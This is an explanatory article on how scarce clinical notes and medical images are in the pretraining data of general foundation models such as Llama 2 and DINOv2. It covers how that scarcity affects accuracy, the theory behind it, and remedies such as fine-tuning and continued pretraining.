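# Under-representation of clinical and other specialised data in foundation-model pretraining: effects on performance, and remedies

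## What general models are trained on and how clinical data differs

A foundation model is a large machine-learning model that a developer trains once on broad data and other people reuse for many tasks. Developers call the first, expensive stage of training pretraining, and the text or images used in it are the pretraining corpus. Most pretraining corpora come from the public web, which has enough text and images for this stage. Hospitals hold X-rays, scans, tissue slides and staff notes about patients, but very little of this material is on the public web. A general model may therefore process such data for the first time when a hospital tries to use the model. Researchers disagree about how much this reduces accuracy and how best to make up for it.

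The main examples here are two models from Meta, Llama 2 for text and DINOv2 for images. Anyone can download their weights (the numbers adjusted during training, also called parameters), so researchers have tested and adapted both models many times on medical data.

### How Llama 2 learned from text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. In pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then computes a loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 if p is 0.5 and 4.6 if p is 0.01. The program adjusts the model's weights slightly to lower the loss, then repeats the process on more text. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct answer is always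 the next token in the text.

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens, 40% more than the first Llama. The report does not name the sources of this data. It describes the data as "publicly available" and states that none came from Meta's own products. The team tried to remove sites known to hold a lot of personal information about private individuals, and gave extra weight to the most factual sources. The report on the first Llama had listed its sources and the share of each. Later Llama reports never restored that breakdown, according to *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026), an audit of what developers disclose about pretraining.

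Nobody outside Meta can calculate how much of Llama 2's corpus is medical. Some of it almost certainly is, since journal abstracts and health websites are public. Patient notes are not public, and the filter for personal information would have tended to exclude any that had leaked onto the web. It is therefore safe to infer that the corpus contains almost no patient notes, though this has not been confirmed.

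### How DINOv2 learned from images

Photographs have no next word to predict, so *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) used a different form of self-supervised learning, which is training in which the data provides its own targets. Two copies of a network, a "student" and a "teacher", receive different crops of the same picture. Each copy turns its crop into a set of probabilities over categories that emerge during training and have no human names. Training adjusts the student to reduce the loss −Σ p_t log p_s, where p_t and p_s are the teacher's and student's probabilities. A crop of a dog's ear and a crop of the whole dog should therefore get similar probabilities. The teacher's weights are a slow-moving average of the student's. A second loss trains the student to match the teacher's output for image patches hidden from the student, which pushes the network to capture local detail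 as well as the overall subject.

The corpus holds 142,109,386 images, and the paper lists every source. The team began with 1.2 billion unique images from crawled web pages and kept those that resembled pictures in existing research collections. The largest collection was ImageNet-22k, with 14 million images of everyday objects, animals and plants. The team added the four most similar web images for each ImageNet-22k image, and 32 for each image in a smaller subset, ImageNet-1k. ImageNet and the web images matched to it account for about 112 million images, or 79% of the total. Most of the rest come from, or were matched to, collections of landmarks, street scenes, rooms, aircraft, cars, flowers, food and pets.

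No medical collection is on the list, so a chest X-ray in the original web pool would have been selected only if it resembled an image in one of the listed collections. Baharoon, Qureshi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating General Purpose Vision Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis*, concluded that the corpus probably contained "very little to no medical images". They inferred this from the selection rule and did not report searching the images.

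### Newer models and undisclosed corpora

Both models date from 2023 and have successors. Meta trained *DINOv3* (2025) on 1.689 billion images it selected from about 17 billion in public Instagram posts, and on standard research collections. Its largest version has 6.7 billion parameters, compared with 1.1 billion for DINOv2. It remains a common general-purpose baseline in medical tests such as *UltraBench 2* (2026), which covers ultrasound.

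On the text side, Llama 3 and Llama 4 followed. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) reports a training mixture of more than 30 trillion tokens of text, images and video. Meta had also changed its policy on sources. The *Meta Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models lists licensed data, public Facebook and Instagram posts, and people's interactions with Meta's chatbot. In 2026 Meta moved on to a model family called Muse. Its *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) presents a downloadable model with 816 billion parameters but does not describe the training data.

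Developers commonly disclose little about their training data. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of disclosure. The average score was 41, and companies did particularly poorly on training data. The eight that keep their model weights closed scored lower than the five that release them. But even models with released weights can lack this information. In Islam and Zaman's audit, none of the 27 models released with weights but little else came with an adequate breakdown of the corpus by subject area.

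Outsiders cannot tell how much medical text went into the leading closed models, from companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, or whether the developers licensed patient records. A poor score by one of these models on a hospital task may therefore have nothing to do with missing data, and a good score does not show that web data was enough.

### Embeddings, linear probes and AUROC

DINOv2 is an encoder. It turns an image into an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents the image, and does not produce a diagnosis. The list has 384 numbers in the smallest version and 1,536 in the largest. Language models form embeddings of text in a similar way, and other models do the same for whole patient records.

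One way to test, with little compute, whether these numbers carry any information about pneumonia is to keep the encoder's weights fixed, compute embeddings for a set of labelled X-rays, and train a single linear layer on those embeddings. The embeddings are called frozen features and the layer a linear probe. The probe can only multiply each number by a weight and add up the results. Here is an invented example with five X-rays, embeddings of only two numbers (a and b), and a probe that has learned the score 2a − b.

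| X-ray | a | b | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Pneumonia 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Healthy 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Healthy 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Healthy 3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.2 |

Medical studies usually evaluate such scores by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Pairing each of the two pneumonia cases with each of the three healthy ones gives six pairs. The first pneumonia case scores higher than all three healthy ones, and the second scores higher than two of them but lower than Healthy 1. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

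AUROC depends only on how a model ranks cases, so it does not show whether a score can be read as a probability. When a disease is rare, a model with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. A low linear-probe result may mean that the embedding lacks the information, or that the information is present but a weighted sum cannot extract it. In the second case, further training of the encoder might make it extractable.

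### Domain shift, and how scans differ from photographs

Domain shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on, and it can hurt performance even between two hospitals. *DINO-MX* (Gokmen and Bumgardner, 2025) cites a system for reading COVID-19 on chest CT that was built with 1,286 scans from several centres and then tested on 400 scans from outside them. On the outside scans, the overlap between its outlines of infected lung tissue and the reference outlines fell from 0.76 to 0.59, on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap stayed at 0.97 for the outline of the whole lung, an easier task that depends less on signs of disease.

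Both sides of that shift were CT scans, but web photographs and medical images differ in more basic ways. A photograph has three colour channels, each with values from 0 to 255. An X-ray has a single greyscale channel and is a flat projection in which ribs, heart and lungs overlap. CT measures how strongly tissue absorbs X-rays, in Hounsfield units, with air near −1000 and soft tissue around 0. Engineers have to compress this range and copy the single channel three times before a model built for photographs can process a CT slice. Gokmen and Bumgardner call this a workaround that may introduce distortions.

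CT and MRI also produce volumes, stacks of slices through the body, whereas DINOv2 takes one flat image at a time. A finding that is clear across ten neighbouring slices can be ambiguous in one. MRI brightness has no fixed unit and varies with the scanner and its settings. PET shows where a radioactive tracer has collected, so a bright spot marks activity rather than an object with edges. Tissue slides do have colour, but it comes from laboratory stains, and the image can be far too large for a model to process at once.

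None of this proves that an encoder trained on photographs must fail. Edges, textures and shapes occur in scans too.

### Clinical notes and biomedical text

In *The Shaky Foundations of Clinical Foundation Models*, Wornow, Xu and colleagues (2023) distinguish clinical text, which staff write while caring for patients, from biomedical text, meaning publications on biomedical topics. A general model can get a great deal of biomedical text from the web but hardly any clinical text.

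The two do not read alike. Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, set a sample note beside an exam question about the same patient. The exam question begins "A 27-year-old male presents to urgent care complaining of chest pain" and continues in full sentences. The note looks like this:

| In the note | Written out |
|---|---|
| 27 yo M p/w CP | 27-year-old man presents with chest pain |
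| Gen: WD/WN | General appearance: well developed, well nourished |
| HEENT: EOMI, PERRLA | Head, eyes, ears, nose and throat: eye movements intact; pupils equal, round, and reactive to light and to near focus |
| Abd: Soft, NT, BS+ | Abdomen: soft, not tender, bowel sounds present |
| Extrem: WWP. No C/C/E | Limbs: warm and well perfused; no clubbing, cyanosis or edema |

Clinicians write this way because they are short of time and their colleagues understand it. Models have more difficulty, partly because many abbreviations are ambiguous ("CA" may mean cancer or California). Jia and colleagues also counted abbreviations and found that some that are routine in clinical notes hardly ever appear in web corpora.

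The difference also affects how to read test results. A model can do well on licensing-exam questions without having to decode a line like those in the table. Jia and colleagues cite a review of more than 500 studies of language models in medicine, only 5% of which used real patient care data for evaluation. About half of the clinical language models that Wornow and colleagues surveyed had never been validated on clinical text.

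### Why clinical data is missing from the web

Privacy law is one reason clinical data is scarce in pretraining corpora. In the United States, the HIPAA Privacy Rule limits what hospitals may disclose about identifiable patients, and in the European Union, the GDPR gives health data special protection. Hospitals can remove identifying details and share the rest, but this is hard to do reliably with free text, where any sentence may contain a name or another clue to the patient's identity.

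Even where the law allows sharing, hospitals decide whether to share their records, and few have done so widely. The same reluctance extends to models trained on those records. Releasing a model can expose some of its training data, since researchers have recovered training examples, including personal information, from the outputs of language models. Wornow and colleagues found that clinical language models were usually released publicly, but that the ones that seemed to perform best, including GatorTron, were not, because their developers had trained them on private records.

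Only a few public datasets are available for training clinical models. Wornow and colleagues reviewed 84 clinical foundation models published before March 2023, 50 of them language models. Nearly all the language models trained on clinical text used a single database, MIMIC-III. It holds about 2 million intensive care notes written between 2001 and 2012 at one Boston hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Researchers must complete training and sign an agreement to get access, so web crawlers do not collect the notes. The standard source of biomedical text was PubMed, with 16 million abstracts and 5 million full articles.

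Together, the journal text and clinical notes come to about 18.5 billion words, mostly from journals. That is equivalent to little more than one per cent of the 2 trillion tokens used to train Llama 2. The notes come from MIMIC-III, so a model that learns clinical language from them learns the habits of one American intensive care unit, and nothing about diseases or treatments that appeared after 2012.

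### Ways of making up for the gap

*Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) describes a typical case in which a hospital wants software that can answer questions about a patient's history from hundreds of old notes. The hospital could use a general model unchanged, adapt one, or build its own. The options below are ordered from those that leave the model untouched to those that replace it. Later options give the new data more influence, but they generally require more of it and more computing power. Training an existing model further can also cause forgetting, in which the model loses abilities it had before.

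- Retrieval: a search system finds relevant documents and places them in the prompt, and the model's weights stay as they are.
- LoRA (low-rank adaptation): training adds small matrices to the model and leaves the original weights fixed.
- Full fine-tuning: training on labelled examples or instructions adjusts all the weights.
- Continued pretraining: the developer resumes pretraining on unlabelled medical text or images, usually with far more data than fine-tuning uses.
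- Task-specific training: a team trains a separate model for one task, usually from random weights, on labelled examples.
- Training on a hospital's own records: the hospital pretrains a new foundation model on its own data and reuses it for many tasks.

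## Theory of why rarely seen material is represented poorly

Pretraining adjusts a model's weights to lower the average loss over the whole corpus. If clinical notes make up a tiny part of the corpus, they have little influence on that average. This is the simplest reason to expect a general model to handle notes badly, but it is incomplete because much of what a model learns from other text also helps with notes.

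### The training loss as a weighted average

Suppose the corpus divides into domains such as news, computer code and clinical notes. Let p_d be the share of tokens that come from domain d, and L_d the model's average loss on that domain. The loss over the whole corpus is

L = Σ p_d L_d

Each training step moves the weights along the negative gradient of L, the direction that lowers L fastest. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so each domain's gradient is multiplied by its share of the tokens. Suppose notes make up 0.01% of the tokens, so that p = 0.0001. A change to the weights that lowers the loss on notes by 1, a very large improvement, lowers L by only 0.0001. A change that lowers the loss on everything else by 0.0002 lowers L by about twice as much. If the model lacks the capacity for both changes, training will tend to favour the second.

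Notes can still benefit from training on other text. Write g_c for the gradient of the loss on clinical notes and g_w for the gradient on the rest of the corpus. One small step of size η changes the loss on notes by approximately

−η [ p |g_c|² + (1 − p) g_c · g_w ]

The first term in the brackets is what the model learns from the notes, and with p = 0.0001 it is close to zero. The second term is the effect of all the other text. The product g_c · g_w is positive when the same change to the weights helps with both, for example when the model learns that fever often goes with infection. It is about zero for an abbreviation that appears only in notes. It is negative when the model learns something from web text that is wrong for notes. A small share of notes therefore does the most harm where the model cannot learn the missing material from other text.

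The formula describes a single step of plain gradient descent. Developers use methods that rescale the gradients, so the formula shows the direction of the effect better than its size. The argument also applies to DINOv2, because its loss is an average over images.

### Share and absolute count

If clinical notes made up an illustrative 0.01% of Llama 2's 2 trillion training tokens, they would still total 200 million tokens, or 400,000 notes of 500 tokens each. An abbreviation used in one note in ten would appear in 40,000 of them, while a disease mentioned in one note in 100,000 would appear in four. The model might learn the abbreviation well and the disease hardly at all, although both belong to the same 0.01%.

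Adding another 2 trillion tokens of web text would halve the share of notes and leave both counts unchanged. The share determines how strongly notes compete for the model's capacity, while the count determines how many chances the model has to learn a particular fact. Developers can miss a problem with either if they watch only the overall loss. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026) reports one case in which pretraining with four-bit numbers to save computation slowed the learning of rare facts, and the loss curve did not show it.

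### Experiments that linked frequency to accuracy

The best-known evidence that language models learn rarely seen facts poorly comes from trivia questions. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) used software to tag the people, places and things in each document of 2.1 terabytes of pretraining text. For each question, they counted the documents that mention both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?" They compared these counts with the accuracy of language models whose training corpora were public. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when about 10 documents were relevant and more than 55% when about 10,000 were.

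The counts of relevant documents are rough. When the team read one document for each of 300 questions, only 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer, and another 27% contained some of it. Human annotators who could see the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that rare questions are not inherently harder.

Kandpal and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on the C4 web corpus, deleted every document relevant to a sample of questions, and trained a second model on the rest. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents. It hardly changed on questions that had few, but the first model had already done badly on those. The deletions removed about 30% of the corpus and shortened training by the same proportion, which made the second model slightly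 worse in general. Even so, the experiment is much stronger evidence of cause than the correlation.

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, did a similar study of models that connect images with text. They counted how often each of 4,029 concepts appeared in both an image and its caption in five training sets, and tested 34 models. Ten were versions of CLIP, which classifies a picture by finding the class name whose embedding best matches the picture's. The other 24 generated pictures from text. Performance rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of a concept's count. If going from 100 examples to 1,000 adds five percentage points, each further five points requires ten times as many examples. The pattern remained when the team removed the 50 million training images most similar to the test images, and when they used entirely synthetic data.

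None of the 17 classification datasets in that study was medical. Because CLIP learns from captions, the result concerns whether a model can connect a name with a picture. DINOv2 uses no text, and an encoder might separate X-rays with pneumonia from healthy ones without having a name for either.

Both studies found that web corpora resemble one another. For each of five corpora, Kandpal and colleagues ranked trivia questions by number of relevant documents, and the rankings correlated at 0.87 to 0.97. A different web crawl is therefore unlikely to supply material missing from the first.

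Later work mostly confirms the link for language models. *NanoKnow* (2026) examined nanochat, a family of small models with a public corpus, and found that accuracy was more than twice as high for answers found in more than 50 documents as for those found in 1 to 5. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) found that the much larger Llama 3.1 70B was still less reliable when writing biographies of obscure people than of well-known ones. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) concludes that larger scale has raised average performance, but failures on rare and specialised knowledge persist.

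*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested 32 models, most of them with undisclosed corpora, so it had to use a public corpus as a stand-in and treats its links between frequency and accuracy as associations. The studies also disagree about whether models still do better on common questions than on rare ones when the prompt already contains the relevant text. In that setting, the older models that Kandpal and colleagues tested did better on rare questions, as people did, whereas nanochat still did better on common ones.

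### Split and ambiguous abbreviations

Clinical shorthand has a further disadvantage that a count of documents does not capture. A model's vocabulary consists mostly of frequent strings of letters, so a common word such as "patient" usually has its own token, while an abbreviation like PERRLA may be split into fragments, perhaps "P", "ERR" and "LA", depending on the tokeniser. Those fragments occur in many unrelated words, so the model has to learn what they mean in combination from rare examples. Models do this successfully with many unusual names, so splitting alone does not make an abbreviation unreadable.

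Ambiguity may matter more. If "CA" appears in 1,000 web documents, meaning California in 990 and cancer in 10, a model that minimises its loss should give cancer a probability of 1% without any context. If "history of breast" is 500 times more likely to come before "CA" when it means cancer than when it means California, adding those words changes the odds to 10 × 500 to 990, or about 5 to 1 in favour of cancer, and raises the probability to 83%.

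In a real note, the neighbouring words may be abbreviations too. If the model has only partly learned their meanings, they might favour cancer by a factor of 50 instead of 500, which would lower the probability to 34%. A rare abbreviation therefore makes others near it harder to interpret. For short forms such as "AB" and "AC", Jia and colleagues often found no clinical use in the web documents they sampled.

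### Information lost in frozen features

An image encoder may discard information that a doctor needs. DINOv2's training program randomly alters crops of a picture, including their brightness, and the network learns to give matching outputs despite these changes, called augmentations. This makes sense for photographs, since a picture of a dog still shows a dog when it is darker. In a PET scan, however, brightness shows tracer uptake, and a doctor may want to know whether uptake fell after treatment.

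In a toy example with three-pixel scans, the scan before treatment is (2, 2, 8) and the scan afterwards is (1, 1, 4). An encoder that removes brightness by dividing each scan by its brightest pixel turns both into (0.25, 0.25, 1), so a linear probe must give them the same score. A deep network in place of the probe would have the same problem, however many labelled scans it is trained on, because if f is the encoder and f(x₁) = f(x₂), then g(f(x₁)) = g(f(x₂)) for any classifier g.

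Fine-tuning the encoder could solve the problem, because the original pixels still differ. If the engineers had rescaled each scan to the same maximum before giving it to the model, even fine-tuning would fail.

DINOv2's public training code applies colour jitter to 80% of crops. The jitter multiplies brightness by a random factor between 0.6 and 1.4 and also alters contrast, saturation and hue. One crop can therefore be more than twice as bright as another from the same picture. The code also turns a fifth of the crops grey and blurs some of them.

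DINOv2's embeddings can still carry information about brightness. The matching is applied to the output of a small extra network, which users remove before they take the embeddings, so the embeddings may keep information that this network discards. The hidden-patch loss that Oquab and colleagues used also favours keeping local detail. A difference in brightness between two scans is therefore more likely to shrink than to vanish. A probe can amplify a small difference by giving it a large weight, but this also amplifies irrelevant differences, such as those in the patient's position.

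Some evidence of such losses comes from other encoders. *Visualizing and Understanding Contrastive Learning* (2022) reconstructed pictures from successive layers of a network trained to match altered versions of the same image, and the colours grew fainter in deeper layers. Xiao, Wang and colleagues point out in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning* (2020) that training a network to disregard colour can make it worse at telling red cars from yellow ones. But *Feature Dropout* (2022) argues that disregarding such properties cannot fully explain why augmentations help. Developers could make a model disregard colour by converting every picture to grey, but they generally do not, because many tasks need colour.

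Researchers who work with scans often change the augmentations. For chest X-rays, *Prior Knowledge-Guided Attention in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2022) dropped colour jitter and small crops from the recipe of DINO, DINOv2's predecessor, but kept mild changes in brightness. *Data-Centric Strategies for Overcoming PET/CT Heterogeneity* (2024), a competition entry, removed blurring to preserve small lesions. However, *LoRe-MIM* (2026) uses brightness scaling when pretraining on PET/CT. Its model learns by reconstructing hidden blocks of the scan, which requires it to keep track of brightness. Whether an augmentation removes information therefore depends on the loss as well as the augmentation.

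### The domain-adaptation bound

A more general theory sets a limit on how badly a classifier can do in a new domain. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a classifier h trained on a source domain S and used on a target domain T. They prove that

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

- ε_T(h) and ε_S(h) are the classifier's error rates on the target and the source.
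- d(S, T) is the divergence between the domains. Take any two classifiers of the permitted kind, such as two linear probes, and measure how often they disagree on source data and on target data. Half the divergence is the largest gap between those two rates that any pair can produce.
- λ is the combined error, on source plus target, of the single classifier h* that does best on both together.

The proof starts from the fact that h can be wrong on the target only where h* is wrong or the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on the target exceeds their rate on the source by at most ½ d(S, T), and they can disagree on the source only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these error rates to ½ d(S, T) gives the bound.

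Suppose a probe has an error of 0.05 on scans from one hospital, λ is 0.10, and some pair of probes disagrees on 2% of those scans but on 62% of the scans from a second hospital. The bound on the probe's error at the second hospital is 0.05 + 0.60 + 0.10 = 0.75, which is worse than guessing, yet its real error there could still be 0.08. The divergence depends on the worst pair of classifiers, which may be unrelated to the probe in use. *Transferability in Deep Learning* (2022) identifies this as the reason the bound is loose, and *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) proposes averaging over classifiers instead.

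The bound is uninformative for transfer from photographs to PET scans. A simple classifier can tell the two kinds of image apart perfectly, which puts ½ d(S, T) at its maximum of 1, and no error rate can exceed 1 anyway. An encoder could still work well on PET scans, because a high upper limit on error doesn't mean the error will be high.

The terms are also difficult to estimate. Calculating λ requires labels from the target domain, as *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes. Estimating the divergence from samples adds another term, which grows with the classifier's flexibility. For a linear probe on DINOv2's 1,536 features, with 10,000 images from each domain and 95% confidence, that term is about 7. Getting it below 0.1 would take about 94 million images from each domain.

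In *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, Breitholtz and Johansson (2023) calculated four newer bounds for neural networks on handwritten digits and chest X-rays, and all four were above 1 on both tasks. Some fell below 1 when they first trained the network briefly on part of the data and measured its complexity from that starting point. The X-ray task was favourable because they had mixed a fifth of the second dataset into the source. A model trained on photographs and used on PET scans has no such overlap. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that making two domains look alike cannot supply labels for cases the source has no information about.

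The theory is more useful for comparing situations than for predicting exact errors. Ben-David and colleagues also analysed training on both domains at once, weighting the target error by α and the source error by 1 − α. The gap between this weighted error and the true target error is at most (1 − α)(½ d(S, T) + λ). This bound is almost the same at α = 0.0001 as with no target data, and it shrinks to zero as α approaches 1. α plays much the same role as a domain's share in the pretraining loss.

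### Shared structure and larger models

There is a good case that rarity matters less than the preceding arguments suggest. Ben-David and colleagues expected adaptation to work in language because parts of speech and sentence structure stay largely the same from one kind of text to another. Photographs and scans likewise share edges, outlines and textures. In these cases, g_c · g_w in the gradient formula is positive, so training on billions of ordinary examples improves performance on clinical material. The argument is somewhat weaker for clinical notes, which often aren't written in grammatical sentences.

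Larger models also learn rarer things. According to *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026), models with 163 million parameters cannot reliably learn rare facts from natural text alone. BLOOM with 176 billion parameters was more than four times as accurate as BLOOM with 560 million, even on questions with over 100,000 relevant documents. On a test of clinical shorthand by Jia and colleagues, the first-generation LLaMA was 54% accurate with 7 billion parameters and 71% accurate with 65 billion.

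It is uncertain how much larger models would help with rarely seen material. Kandpal and colleagues extended BLOOM's trend and estimated that a model would need a quadrillion (10¹⁵) parameters to match people on rare questions, though elsewhere in the paper they give a figure above 10¹⁸. Such a long extrapolation is unreliable, and it assumes that nothing except size improves. Models of similar size have improved on the shorthand test, where Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, scored 83%, well above the older LLaMA of nearly the same size. In medical imaging, larger models help less consistently. *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that larger versions of DINOv3 were not reliably better.

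### Predictions

If frequency limits a language model's accuracy on clinical abbreviations, the model should be more accurate on those that appear more often in their clinical sense in the pretraining corpus. Among abbreviations that appear equally often in that sense, it should be less accurate on ambiguous ones such as CA than on unambiguous ones such as PERRLA.

General image encoders should do well when a diagnosis depends on outlines and textures, and worse when it depends on the level of brightness. The weak results on PET that Liu and colleagues report fit this prediction, but PET also differs from photographs in other ways, and their weak results on electron microscopy need another explanation. A sharper test is to compare fine-tuning the encoder with training a more powerful classifier on frozen features. If the embeddings have lost the diagnostic information, the classifier should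 improve results little and fine-tuning should improve them a lot. If the classifier closes the performance gap, the embeddings already contained the information.

Continued pretraining on clinical notes raises their share of the training data from almost nothing to most or all of it. This should help more with reading notes than with exam questions written in ordinary prose, and should help small base models more than large ones. It should also make the model forget some of what it learned from web text, because that text is now little or none of the training data.

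Retrieval should help with rare facts, which fit easily into a prompt. It should help much less when the model cannot read the shorthand in the retrieved documents, and it cannot restore brightness information that an image encoder has discarded.

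## Counts of clinical language in training corpora

To test whether a language model handles common abbreviations better than rare ones, researchers need to be able to search its pretraining corpus. Meta has not released Llama 2's corpus, so Jia and colleagues searched three open corpora and tested models that correspond to them.

| Corpus | Tokens | Models |
|---|---|---|
| RedPajama v1 | 1.2 trillion | LLaMA (7 to 65 billion parameters), Alpaca 7B |
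| Dolma v1.7 | 2.3 trillion | OLMo Instruct 7B |
| C4 | 0.15 trillion | Flan-T5 11B |

RedPajama is an open reconstruction of the first LLaMA model's training corpus, so counts in RedPajama only approximate those in the original. The team also tested two Llama 3 models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, none of which has a public training corpus.

### Estimating the number of relevant documents

A plain search counts too many documents. Pages that contain both "CA" and "cancer" include some about cancer clinics in California. For each abbreviation, the team counted the documents that contained both the short form and its expansion, drew a sample of up to 500, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o decide which of them used the short form in its clinical sense. The estimate is

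N̂ = N × (n_relevant / n)

where N is the number of documents containing both terms and n is the size of the sample. If 10,000 documents contain both and 150 of 500 sampled documents are relevant, the estimate is 3,000.

This method misses documents that use "fx" for fracture and never spell it out. The team therefore made a second estimate the same way, using all documents containing the short form, and kept the larger of the two.

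The second estimate is unreliable for short forms that have many other uses. If one document in 1,000 containing "AC" uses it clinically, a sample of 500 has a 61% chance of including no such document, and the estimate would then be zero however many the corpus contains. For very short acronyms, the team used only the first estimate. The search index for RedPajama went offline during the study, so the RedPajama counts use the average share of relevant documents in Dolma and C4.

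### The CASI and MedLingo tests

CASI is an older test made from snippets of real clinical notes, each with an acronym that has several possible meanings. After filtering, the team used 5,887 snippets covering 59 acronyms and 147 meanings. Some snippets contain the answer, for example by mentioning an "enterocutaneous fistula" shortly before an "EC fistula".

Jia and colleagues built MedLingo to avoid such clues. They took 3,317 discharge notes from MIMIC-IV, a later release of records from the Boston hospital that supplied MIMIC-III. A program extracted strings that looked like abbreviations and discarded common English words. They chose 100 terms that ranged from rare to frequent in the notes and worked out each meaning from the surrounding text. They drafted a question for each term with an OpenAI model, then revised it by hand to keep the context minimal.

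The model completes a sentence such as "In a clinical note that mentions a high creat, creat stands for". The prompt uses that sentence as its worked example, and the paper gives the answer as "creatine", although the usual meaning is creatinine. Three language models graded the answers, and the team decided the grades for the 4.6% on which the models disagreed.

### Frequency in notes and frequency online

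Terms that fill hospital notes can be almost absent from the web. The table gives some of the team's estimates.

| Term | Meaning | Relevant documents in Dolma | Relevant documents in C4 | Occurrences in MIMIC-IV notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HKS | heel-knee-shin test | 1 | 0 | 6,457 |
| AVSS | afebrile, vital signs stable | 12 | 0 | 10,766 |
| ppx | prophylaxis | 594 | 44 | 20,231 |
| EOMI | extraocular movements intact | 875 | 193 | 179,351 |
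| PRN | as needed | 91,284 | 31,815 | 1,043,282 |
| GBM | glioblastoma | 204,479 | 29,267 | 1,824 |

Every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet got AVSS ("afebrile, vital signs stable") wrong. People rarely publish articles about patients whose vital signs are stable. GBM, a brain tumour, shows the opposite pattern, perhaps because people publish a lot about it and few of the hospital's patients had it.

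Across all 100 terms, the rank correlation between the MIMIC-IV and Dolma counts was 0.15 (p = 0.13, 95% confidence interval roughly −0.05 to 0.34), where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order. A strong relationship is therefore very unlikely, at least for this hospital, though a weak one is possible. According to the paper, all the terms came from the hospital's intensive care patients, and other departments use other shorthand.

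### Frequency and accuracy

The counts support the prediction that models do better on abbreviations that appear more often in their clinical sense. On CASI, the rank correlation between a term's estimated count and a model's accuracy ranged from 0.56 to 0.72, depending on the model and the corpus. Without the correction for false matches, it ranged from 0.44 to 0.66.

LLaMA 7B's accuracy correlated more strongly with counts in Dolma (0.64) than with counts in RedPajama (0.56), the closest available match to its training corpus. Flan-T5 was trained on C4, but its accuracy also correlated slightly more strongly with counts in Dolma. These results weaken the case that the counts measure what each model learned from its own data. Because web corpora resemble one another, a count in any of them mostly indicates how common a usage is online.

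Larger models needed fewer examples. The next table shows how accuracy on some CASI terms changed with LLaMA's size. The team chose these terms because the smallest model did unusually well or badly on them given their frequency.

| Term and meaning | Relevant documents | 7B | 13B | 33B | 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVP, a chemotherapy combination | 381 | 76% | 72% | 86% | 92% |
| AMA, advanced maternal age | 844 | 0% | 0% | 77% | 94% |
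| PD, phosphate dehydrogenase | 1,889 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| DC, discharge | 29,024 | 31% | 38% | 66% | 72% |
| OP, operative | 167,626 | 28% | 78% | 28% | 40% |

Scores generally improve with size, but unevenly. DC and OP scored low despite having tens of thousands of relevant documents, which fits the other prediction about abbreviations, that ambiguity hurts accuracy even when a term is common. DC can also mean direct current, which had 120,562 documents. The evidence is only suggestive, because every acronym in CASI has more than one meaning and the team did not compare ambiguous terms with unambiguous ones of equal frequency.

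Jia and colleagues suggest that practitioners could estimate a model's performance in a clinical subspecialty by examining training corpora alone. The AMA row gives reason to doubt this, because it pairs the same 844 documents with accuracies of 0% and 94%. Counts can help predict which terms a given model will handle least accurately, but the model's overall score also depends on its size and training.

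### Medical models on MedLingo

If missing clinical text causes the errors, adding it should reduce them. The team tested seven medical models made by training general models further.

| Medical model | Added data | Base model score | Medical model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Me-LLaMA 13B | PubMed text and MIMIC clinical notes | 0.61 (Llama 2) | 0.84 |
| Meditron 8B | PubMed articles and clinical guidelines | 0.49 (Llama 2) | 0.62 |
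| Meditron 70B | PubMed articles and clinical guidelines | 0.73 (Llama 2) | 0.81 |
| Clinical Camel 70B | Chat transcripts, PubMed articles, exam questions | 0.73 (Llama 2) | 0.80 |
| MedAlpaca 7B | Open medical datasets | 0.50 (Alpaca) | 0.52 |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | Undisclosed biomedical data | 0.64 (Llama 3) | 0.64 |
| OpenBioLLM 70B | Undisclosed biomedical data | 0.83 (Llama 3) | 0.80 |

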